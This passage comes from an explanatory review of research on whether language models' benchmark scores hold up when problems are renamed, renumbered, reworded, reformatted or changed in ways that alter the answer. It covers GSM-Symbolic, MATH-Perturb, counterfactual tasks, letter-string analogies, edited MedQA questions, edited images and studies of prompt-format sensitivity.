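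Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in all the originals with those in all the variants and found that the variants had larger ones. The share of numbers below a given size can be as much as 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that the variants had more three-digit answers but argued that models could easily handle them. They checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. The difference is small, but in a problem with four calculations it would lower the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would account for about two points of the model's eight-point fall, so arithmetic contributes to the fall but is unlikely to be the main cause.

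Długosz and colleagues made a similar adjustment for each of the eight models with a significant fall. They measured the size of the numbers in a problem by adding their base-10 logarithms. The original jam problem from the first section, with the numbers 4, 6 and 9, would get 2.3, and the variant with 7, 8 and 19 would get 3.0. They added this measure to the equation so that b would show only the difference between originals and variants with numbers of similar size.

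| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
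| Gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

After the adjustment for number size, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Długosz and colleagues say that number size accounts for these cases, but the odds ratios only partly support this. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio moved a good part of the way towards 1, which means no difference. For Gemma-2b, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the result lost significance mainly because it had been close to the threshold. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, larger numbers do not explain the fall at all.

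The evidence that arithmetic errors contribute to the fall is clearer for Phi-2. Długosz and colleagues also asked the models to write a short program for each problem and had a computer do the calculations. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its 20-point fall disappeared. Phi-2 could apparently find the right steps for the new problems but miscalculated when it did the arithmetic itself. For five of the other models, any change in the format of the worked examples made the fall insignificant, even when the model still did its own arithmetic, so their falls may depend partly on the prompt.

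The effect of larger numbers is easier to see in a test that deliberately varies their size. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) wrote templates for 250 GSM8K problems. For each problem, they generated 1,000 variants with numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999. Llama-3.1-70B scored 97.2% on the originals, 88.8% on the variants with the smaller range and 52.1% on those with the larger range. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored 88.0%, 64.6% and 28.9%.

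Yang and colleagues then separated calculation errors from reasoning errors. Another language model rewrote each wrong solution with letters in place of numbers. In one problem, Fabian buys x kilograms of apples at z dollars per kilogram and y packs of sugar at p dollars less per pack, so the right formula is xz + (z − p)y. If the rewritten solution gave the right formula, Yang and colleagues counted the mistake as a calculation error, and otherwise as a reasoning error. In a trial, the rewriting worked about 90% of the time, so the shares of the two kinds of error are approximate.

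On average across the six models, calculation errors affected 3% of answers to the original problems, 18% with smaller numbers and 45% with larger ones. Most of the drop with larger numbers therefore came from bad arithmetic, as expected when a problem requires multiplying two four-digit numbers without a calculator. But reasoning errors also rose, from 10% on the originals to 14% with smaller numbers and 19% with larger ones. That share would have stayed the same if the models' choice of method did not depend at all on the numbers.

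Scores fall more in this test than in GSM-Symbolic, even with the smaller numbers. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues took their original problems from GSM8K's training set. If developers trained their models on those problems, the starting scores overstated the models' general ability.

### Consistency on single problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They accept that the differences they found are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject treating each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. Suppose a pupil has mastered primary-school problems but not secondary-school ones, and takes a test with ten of each. The pupil will score 50% every time. In their view, a model that understands a problem should likewise solve it whatever names it contains, and a model that does not should fail every time. Gemma2-9b,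 however, failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved.

Whether a model gives the same result on an original and its variants matters more for stability than whether its average score fell. A model could solve the same share of originals and variants while solving different ones. Długosz and colleagues report how often a model got an original and all 50 of its variants right, or all of them wrong. Gemma-2-27b-it, the largest model they tested, did so on 56% of templates, Phi-3.5-mini on 33% and Gemma-7b on only 10%. Even the largest model gave mixed results on 44 of the 100 templates. The models used greedy decoding, so the mixed results should come from the changed text rather than from random word choices.

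Getting all 51 versions right is a strict standard, though. A model with a 98% chance of solving each version would do so only 36% of the time. Mixed results on a template may therefore reflect a single error, and these percentages do not show the number of errors.

A more distinctive sign of memorisation would be a model solving an original and then failing nearly all its variants. Długosz and colleagues counted the templates on which a model's accuracy on the original and on the variants differed by more than 80 points. They found between 2 and 10 per 100 templates, depending on the model. These templates are good candidates for memorisation, but not proof of it, because the count also includes originals that a model failed while solving nearly all the variants. A single slip on an easy original would produce that pattern.

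A model that is inconsistent in this way might still be reasoning, depending on how many slips we would allow a reasoner. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people make mistakes too, but believe that people would vary very little on such simple problems. They did not test any people on the variants. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites GSM-Symbolic as evidence for the stronger interpretation, that models rely on memorised solution templates. The results are compatible with that for a few problems and a few models, but they do not establish it for language models in general. They also come mostly from small models released in 2023 and 2024.

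### Newer tests and deliberately difficult variants

The effect of new numbers can depend heavily on the problems. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) took problems that each model had already solved and replaced the numbers automatically. Google's open model Gemma4 solved 74% of the altered problems from GSM8K, but over 98% of those from MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of simpler arithmetic problems. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS solved 98.8% of the altered MAWPS problems and all of those from MultiArith.

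Keeping only the problems a model has solved sets its starting score at 100%, so any random error on the variants looks like a loss of ability. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each problem would appear to fall by five points. Gemma4's 26-point fall is too large to explain this way unless its accuracy on the whole of GSM8K was far below 95%. Some of the fall could come from faulty variants, since automatically replacing numbers is more likely to introduce errors when a problem has several linked quantities.

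Most template tests draw their variants at random, which may miss the hardest ones. In one GSM-Symbolic template, a cook peels some food at one speed and sautés it at another, and the model has to find the total time. The template allows about 20,000 combinations of numbers alone, before excluding those that don't divide evenly, and 50 random draws cover very few of them. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for variants that a model was likely to fail. They used templates for school mathematics, finance and engineering, and tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families.

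The search needs a measure of how hard a variant is for a particular model. Mondorf and colleagues collected 200 variants of a template that the model had solved and recorded the average of its internal activity during each answer, as a list of numbers. For a new variant, they calculated

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the list for the new answer, μ is the average of the 200 lists, and Σ describes how those lists normally vary. A large distance means that the model is processing this variant unusually. When they compared a wrong answer with a right one from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, the wrong answer had the larger distance about 80% of the time. The search then changed one name or number at a time and kept the changes that increased the distance.

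Scores on the variants found by the search fell up to five times as far below the original scores as scores on random variants did. Scores on random variants estimate how well a model will do on a typical new version of a problem, while the search shows how badly it can do when someone picks the version. The search keeps the solution method the same but can make the arithmetic harder, so some of the extra failures may be due to awkward numbers.

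Rewording a problem can also lower scores, though usually by less. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), Claude Opus's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 72.1% after rewording, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 89.2% to 84.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose slightly from 96.1% to 96.4%.

### Irrelevant information

The largest falls in the GSM-Symbolic study came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to each problem, rather than just changing names and numbers. They called this set GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

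GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1% on the set with distractors, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added eight solved versions of the same problem to the prompt, without the distractor, some of the weaker models improved a good deal, but the other models changed little. These falls are too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse with the distractors than on the original problems.

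But the drops in score support a conclusion about reasoning only if the added clauses are irrelevant. Some clearly are. One problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably think it matters, because people usually mention details for a reason and school problems tend to give only the numbers that are needed.

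A re-run in March 2026 tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their distractor set, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. On these, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the 945 distractors and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models scored 0 to 2 points lower with the distractors than without them, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

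This suggests that much of the fall came from how models interpreted unclear questions. GPT-4o, the strongest general-purpose chat model in the original study, was also nearly unaffected by the distractors that passed the check. Its 32-point fall in 2024 may therefore reflect the distractors more than its ability to do school arithmetic.

The re-run's distractors may differ from the original ones, although the similar fall in scores before filtering suggests that they were comparable. With only 117 problems, the margin of error for a model scoring 95% is about four points either way, so the re-run could miss a small effect. The judgements of relevance were also unreliable. When Claude Opus 4.6 served as a second judge, one judge accepted 12% of the distractors and the other 36%. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Scores showed no clear fall with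 either judge's selection.

Both judges were also language models. If a clause tends to mislead language models, a judge may call it ambiguous for the same reason, and the filter will then remove the cases the test was designed to find. One rejected distractor was a statement that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before. Like the remark about last year's prices in Liam's problem, it should not confuse a careful reader who is asked about the price now. Asking people to solve the same problems would show which rejected clauses are unclear and which only mislead models.

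## Do models notice when a small edit changes the right answer or method?

A model that subtracts the five small kiwis uses an irrelevant detail. A model can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a detail that matters, such as the words "all but" in the jam problem, and solving the familiar problem instead of the new one.

The old method still works when a test changes only names and numbers, so a model could pass every such test and still fail when an edit requires a different method.

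A lower score after such an edit may also reflect extra difficulty, but the wrong answers can help show whether the model missed the change. A model that gives the original answer, 15, to the "all but" version has probably solved the old problem, while one that answers 12 has made some other mistake.

### Hard edits to competition problems

MATH-Perturb makes a simple edit and a hard edit to each of 279 competition problems. The original method still solves the problem after the simple edit, but not after the hard one. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on all three versions. They did not let the models run code, because a short search program can solve many of the problems. The table gives results for six models. The last column shows how many of a model's wrong answers to the hard versions would have been correct for the original problems.

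| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Wrong answers that match the original's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

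All 18 models scored lower on the hard versions than on the originals. o1-mini scored almost the same on the simple edits as on the originals, so it could apply its methods to new numbers.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. In 10 of these, the three sit in consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle. The answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

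In the hard version, the three people present in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the 10 people, and that person's two neighbours can present in either order, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 valid choices. The answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly required all three to sit together, but it applied no further condition and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues gave it the problem 20 times. Ten of its answers were wrong, three of them because of this mistake. The researchers call this memorisation, although someone who had never seen the original problem might also stop at "all three sit together".

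Another of their examples is harder to explain as an ordinary slip. The original asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard version replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 under n with 3, and asks for the smallest solution, which is 10. In one run, o1-mini worked out correctly that 10 and 13 are both solutions, and then gave both as its answer. It got the problem right in 15 of 20 runs, and all five mistakes were of this kind. Difficulty cannot explain them, because the model had already done the harder mathematics. It gave all the solutions, as the original problem had asked.

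### How much of the fall comes from memorised methods?

The hard versions were designed to be harder than the originals, and many of the errors, such as arithmetic mistakes, missed cases and gaps in mathematical knowledge, were unrelated to the original problems. Huang and colleagues did not test people on the problems, so we don't know how much a good human solver's score would fall.

To estimate what share of errors came from memorised methods, the researchers read 20 errors from each of two of the stronger models, focusing on problems where the model had solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation.

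There were 56 such problems for o1-mini. If the 20 errors were typical, memorised methods would account for about 22 of the 56, or 8 percentage points of a fall of about 16. But with only 20 errors, the true share due to memorised methods could be between about 19% and 64%, or 4 to 13 points. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement of what caused each error, which can be debatable, as in the round-table problem.

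The last column of the table needs less judgement, but it misses some cases. A model that applies the old method to new numbers will usually get a wrong answer that differs from the original problem's answer, so the column doesn't count it. It also wouldn't count the answer "10 and 13". A few of the matches it does count may be coincidences.

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had stored whole solutions. They found only one case of a model repeating its old solution word for word, when Gemma-2-9b gave an identical response to both versions of a problem. Scores also fell by about the same amount on problems from the training set as on those from the test set. For o1-mini, they fell from 93.9% to 79.3% on the training problems and from 94.8% to 77.4% on the test problems. Developers are more likely to have trained on the training problems, so this is some evidence against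 simple contamination, though both sets are public.

Another experiment added the original problem and its solution to the prompt as a worked example. This should help a model that lacks a technique, but could mislead one that tends to confuse the original problem with the hard version. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 hard versions that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved, so its score did not change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 and lost 27.

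Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since o1-mini's answers to the same problem vary between runs. Huang and colleagues also tried a random worked example from the same branch of mathematics. With the random example, o1-mini scored 76.0%, compared with 78.5% with the original problem and solution. The original may have misled o1-mini on some problems, but overall the model did no worse with it than with a random example, and nearly all the models they tried did better with the original.

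All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores should not be taken as estimates for current models.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Editing competition problems makes them harder in many ways. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead kept each of 11 tasks but changed one of its rules, and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2.

Their simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in another base. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. So 27 + 35 is 63, because seven and five make one nine with three left over. A model that overlooks the base will answer 62.

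A model might fail because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given number. The table shows GPT-4's results on four of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule: score | Altered rule: score | Comprehension check |
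|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One feature must be mixed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 usually understood the altered rules but often failed to apply them. Its 53.6% accuracy on the chess openings is close to guessing, since half of the openings were legal.

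All four models tended to do better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16, which needs six extra digits, but only 56.5% in base 11, which needs one. This suggests that how often a rule appears in the training data matters more than how far it is from the usual one. Sums in base 9 might also be harder than in base 10 because they tend to have slightly more digits, but that explanation doesn't fit the results in other bases well.

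Despite these failures, GPT-4 could learn at least some of the altered arithmetic from examples. One worked example raised its base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%. With 16 examples, it scored 88.4% in base 9, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some general skill with procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

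They did not test people, but they expected that people would do worse under an altered rule when hurried and could adapt with enough time. That seems plausible for base 9, which most adults could work out slowly on paper. The percentages describe models from early 2023, but many later tests followed the same design.

### The dispute over letter strings

One such test does have a human comparison. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on several kinds of analogy puzzle. In one kind, the string "abcd" changes to "abce", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer "ijkm".

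In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) set similar puzzles in invented alphabets. They moved 2 to 20 letters to new positions or replaced the alphabet with a sequence of symbols, and they included the new alphabet in the prompt. If "e" and "m" swap places, for example, the letter after "l" is "e", so "ijkl" should become "ijke". A model that uses the ordinary alphabet instead will answer "ijkm".

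GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people attempted the puzzles, with each person attempting 14. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse in the altered ones and worst with symbols. On the most complex puzzles, everyone did badly (people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%), so the difference in stability is clear only on puzzles that people find easy.

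Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the models had trouble with counting, not with analogy. Finding the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar list requires keeping track of positions, which language models are known to do badly. To test this, they let a January 2024 version of GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, the model used code mainly to look up the positions of letters.

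With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved by two. Its results did not differ significantly from those of 196 people, but without code it did significantly worse than they did. It did about equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had not memorised the puzzles. It failed nine of the ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a letter two places on, and in those nine it had not used code to check the size of the step.

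Some puzzles have a second, less abstract rule that fits the example. For instance, a solver may see two letters change places and conclude that the rule is to swap the second and fourth letters, when the intended rule is to sort the string. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) followed a valid rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Marking such answers wrong may understate the ability of both people and models.

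The counting explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The prompt told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning first and usually did, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. With 60 puzzles of each kind, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so a moderate gap between GPT-4 and people could have gone undetected.

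Difficulty with counting also explains some of the failures better than others. It is a weaker explanation for failures to replace a letter with its successor, because Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, and the replacement requires little more than that.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested three-by-three grids of digits, in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the blank. When they moved the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. In a separate check on a simple grid, GPT-4 correctly said where the blank was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, which was 79.2%. The drop therefore seems specific to moving the blank. When the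 blank comes last, the answer is also the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict.

Much of the disagreement is about which claim the test should support. Letting GPT-4 use code to find letter positions seems fair if the test is meant to show that it can recognise an analogy. But the results contradict the claim that its score with the ordinary alphabet predicts its score with another alphabet under the same conditions.

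### Exam questions without the right option

A very small edit to a multiple-choice question can change the correct choice. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that none of the remaining options was correct, and 68 questions passed this check.

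All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each got between 18 and 25 fewer questions right. The individual figures are imprecise because there were so few questions. For example, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

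The edit changes the task somewhat, although Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning stays the same, so a model that reasons should keep its score. A model that is unsure can answer the original question by picking the most plausible option, but to answer the edited one it has to be confident enough to reject every treatment or diagnosis on the list. A doctor who expects one of the listed treatments to be right might also choose the least bad one. Bedi and colleagues did not give the edited questions to doctors, so we cannot tell how much of the drop in scores is specific to language models.

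The fall still matters for how we interpret the original score. Real medical cases don't come with a list of options that includes the right one. If a model can identify the right answer only when it is listed, its exam score overstates how well it would do without the list.

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy. In 2026, UNED's *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a summary of research at Spain's distance-learning university, reported on a similar change to the answers in multiple-choice benchmarks. Recent models trained explicitly to reason had much smaller drops, while a model's size was a poor predictor of its drop. This fits the results of Bedi and colleagues, in which the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. But UNED also reports that current models still have difficulty reaching an answer by elimination.

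Writing new questions does not test for the same weakness. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, also from 2026, found that models scored close to the maximum on both published and newly written questions, which makes it unlikely that they were just repeating memorized answers. But the new questions were still multiple-choice, so a model that relies on finding the right option in the list could do well on both sets.

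### Familiar objects with one part changed

When researchers edit a picture of something familiar, they can often predict what a model will answer if it relies on what it already knows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of well-known things, for example giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count the legs or stripes.

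All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly, but they averaged 17.05% on the edited ones. They did worst on some of the most familiar subjects, scoring 2.1% on animals with an extra leg. Across all the topics, 75.7% of answers matched the answer Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge, such as four legs for the puma. This is much stronger evidence than the scores alone that the models were answering the familiar question.

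The models could have scored perfectly on the unedited pictures without counting, though, because anyone who recognises a puma can say that it has four legs without looking at them. The comparison therefore shows that the models knew the usual answer, but not how well they would count the parts of an unfamiliar object.

Part of the failure may be difficulty with counting. Vo and colleagues also made grids of shapes in which one cell broke the pattern, and asked models what was in that cell. The models could not have known these grids from the internet, yet they scored only 22.4%. Just over half of their wrong answers followed the pattern in the surrounding cells. Models specially trained in counting did better on the whole benchmark, but still scored only 36.0%.

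Other results suggest that recognising the object made the counting worse. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, the average score rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. They also trained a simple classifier on the output of the systems' image-processing components, and it gave the right number of legs about 95% of the time. So the information about the extra leg was available inside these systems but usually did not affect the answer.

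People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. Some of the images were evidently hard to judge quickly, but people did much better than the models.

Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely raised their scores, and showing them examples of edited animals did not help. Worked examples had helped GPT-4 far more with base-9 addition. Letting o4-mini crop and zoom into pictures raised its score by only about two points, partly because it used those tools on 30% of the questions.

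Average accuracy varied by less than one point over five repetitions of each experiment. GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models that Vo and colleagues tried, did similarly badly.

### Familiar answers from 2026 models

Newer language models still sometimes answer from prior expectations when reasoning would lead to a different answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on such questions. In every model family, it found cases where a model failed to use relevant knowledge that separate probe questions suggested it had. Gemini helped write some of the questions, which makes the results a poor basis for ranking the models but would not explain failures in all of them.

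In May 2026, the blogger chorrocks ran a much less formal test that shows what such a failure can look like. *The Carwash Test, Part II* asked a range of models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is good advice for most short trips, but here it leaves the car at home. Of 51 scored runs, 11 clearly passed, 21 clearly failed, and the rest fell in between.

Each run was a single attempt at one question, so the totals are weak evidence of how often models make this mistake. But GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in the same words, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Four independent mistakes would be unlikely to produce identical text. More likely, the question triggered a response the models had learned for ordinary short trips.

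## How much does the wording or format of a question matter?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers or score when someone rewords or reformats the same question. A model's answer should change when an edit changes the right answer, but not when the edit only changes the wording or layout.

Rewording a question can lower models' scores or change their ranking, and either can happen without the other. For example, the ranking stays the same if every model loses eight points, but it can change without moving the average score if some models gain and others lose.

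### Separators, capitals and spaces

The best-known early evidence comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. One version might label a text "Passage:" and another "PASSAGE:". Versions might also separate the parts of the prompt with a line break or a pair of vertical bars, and label the options with letters or Roman numerals.

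Across ten random formats per task, the scores of Llama 2 and Falcon models typically differed by 7.5 percentage points between a model's best and worst format. In one case, the gap reached 76 points for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 had a typical gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56.

Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would put the loser ahead by at least two points. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant.

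These models are old. Also, for their main results, Sclar and colleagues took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, rather than marking what the model wrote. This method later drew criticism.

### Paraphrases and synonyms

Later studies reworded the questions themselves. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and on five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. The answer options stayed the same. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings of a question 70% to 85% of the time.

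Models usually scored lower when questions were reworded. Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one wording of each question at random. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models had an original score above the range covered by the middle half of these versions, five had one within it and one had one below it. This count shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because with thousands of questions the random choice of wordings barely changes a model's average, and a drop of a fraction of a point is enough to put a model among the 28.

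Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of the 34 models. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in the opposite order, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. A tau of 0.9 would mean that about 28 of the 561 pairs of models changed places. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and most pairs were too far apart for a paraphrase to reverse their order. Any pairs that swapped probably had similar scores, and such pairs are also the hardest to choose between.

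In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) separated changes of vocabulary from changes of grammar. They used a Llama model to replace words with synonyms in one set of questions and to change only the sentence structure in another, for example from active to passive. They tested 23 models on MMLU, on the reading test SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions scored out of 50 per case.

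| Benchmark | Change | Average fall | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Synonyms | 7.7 percentage points | 0.98 |
| MMLU | Sentence structure | 1.6 percentage points | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | Synonyms | 3.4 percentage points | 0.93 |
| SQuAD | Sentence structure | 2.7 percentage points | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | Synonyms | 1.25 points out of 50 | 0.89 |
| AMEGA | Sentence structure | 0.54 points out of 50 | 0.87 |

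Replacing words with synonyms in MMLU caused the largest fall in scores but barely changed the models' ranking. The ranking changed more on SQuAD and AMEGA, perhaps because many of the models have similar scores on those benchmarks. For example, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th place on SQuAD when the sentence structure was changed.

The large fall in MMLU scores may reflect poor synonyms more than the abilities of the models tested. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, but the rewriting model changed it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed the wrong option "Expectancy-value", another technical term, to "Anticipation-benefit". The model had been told to keep such terms, but Kostić and colleagues do not report that anyone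 checked whether it did.

The similarity of the losses also suggests that the synonyms damaged some questions. All 11 models that had scored above 75% on the original MMLU lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. We would expect such similar losses if the same questions had been spoiled for every model, but a weakness that the models share could also produce them.

### Typing errors and quotation marks

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues applied a wider range of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Some changes damage words, for example with typing errors or extra spaces. Others add characters before and after the question, add context such as a persona for the model to adopt, or paraphrase the question. The table shows average scores for four of the eight models, tested without worked examples in the prompt.

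| Model | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks around the question | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 21.9% | 45.3% |

Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases did little harm to any of the eight models except GPT-5. Typing errors hurt all eight, but at the default setting each word had a 50% chance of getting one. A check of 2,400 questions with damaged words found that 99.8% still contained everything needed for the answer. The questions may still have been hard to read, and the researchers did not test how much the errors would slow people down or mislead them.

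Without worked examples, putting five quotation marks on each side of the question lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, by an average of 21.6 points, the largest average drop in that setting. The same change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.9 points.

A single change alters the ranking in 63% of cases, but this figure covers only the six open models, not Claude or GPT-5. It includes any change of order, however small, and two of the six models had original scores less than two points apart. Quotation marks and line breaks affected the ranking most, while extra spaces around punctuation had little effect.

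### Dividing the variation in two

A model's results vary because some questions are harder for it than others, and because it may answer the same question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Jo and Wilson's equation separates ability from phrasing in a single result, while Brittlebench divides the variance of all the results between these two sources. For example, if a model answers four questions in four wordings each, Brittlebench's method divides the variance across all 16 answers into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wordings.

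| Question | Wordings answered correctly | Share correct, p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
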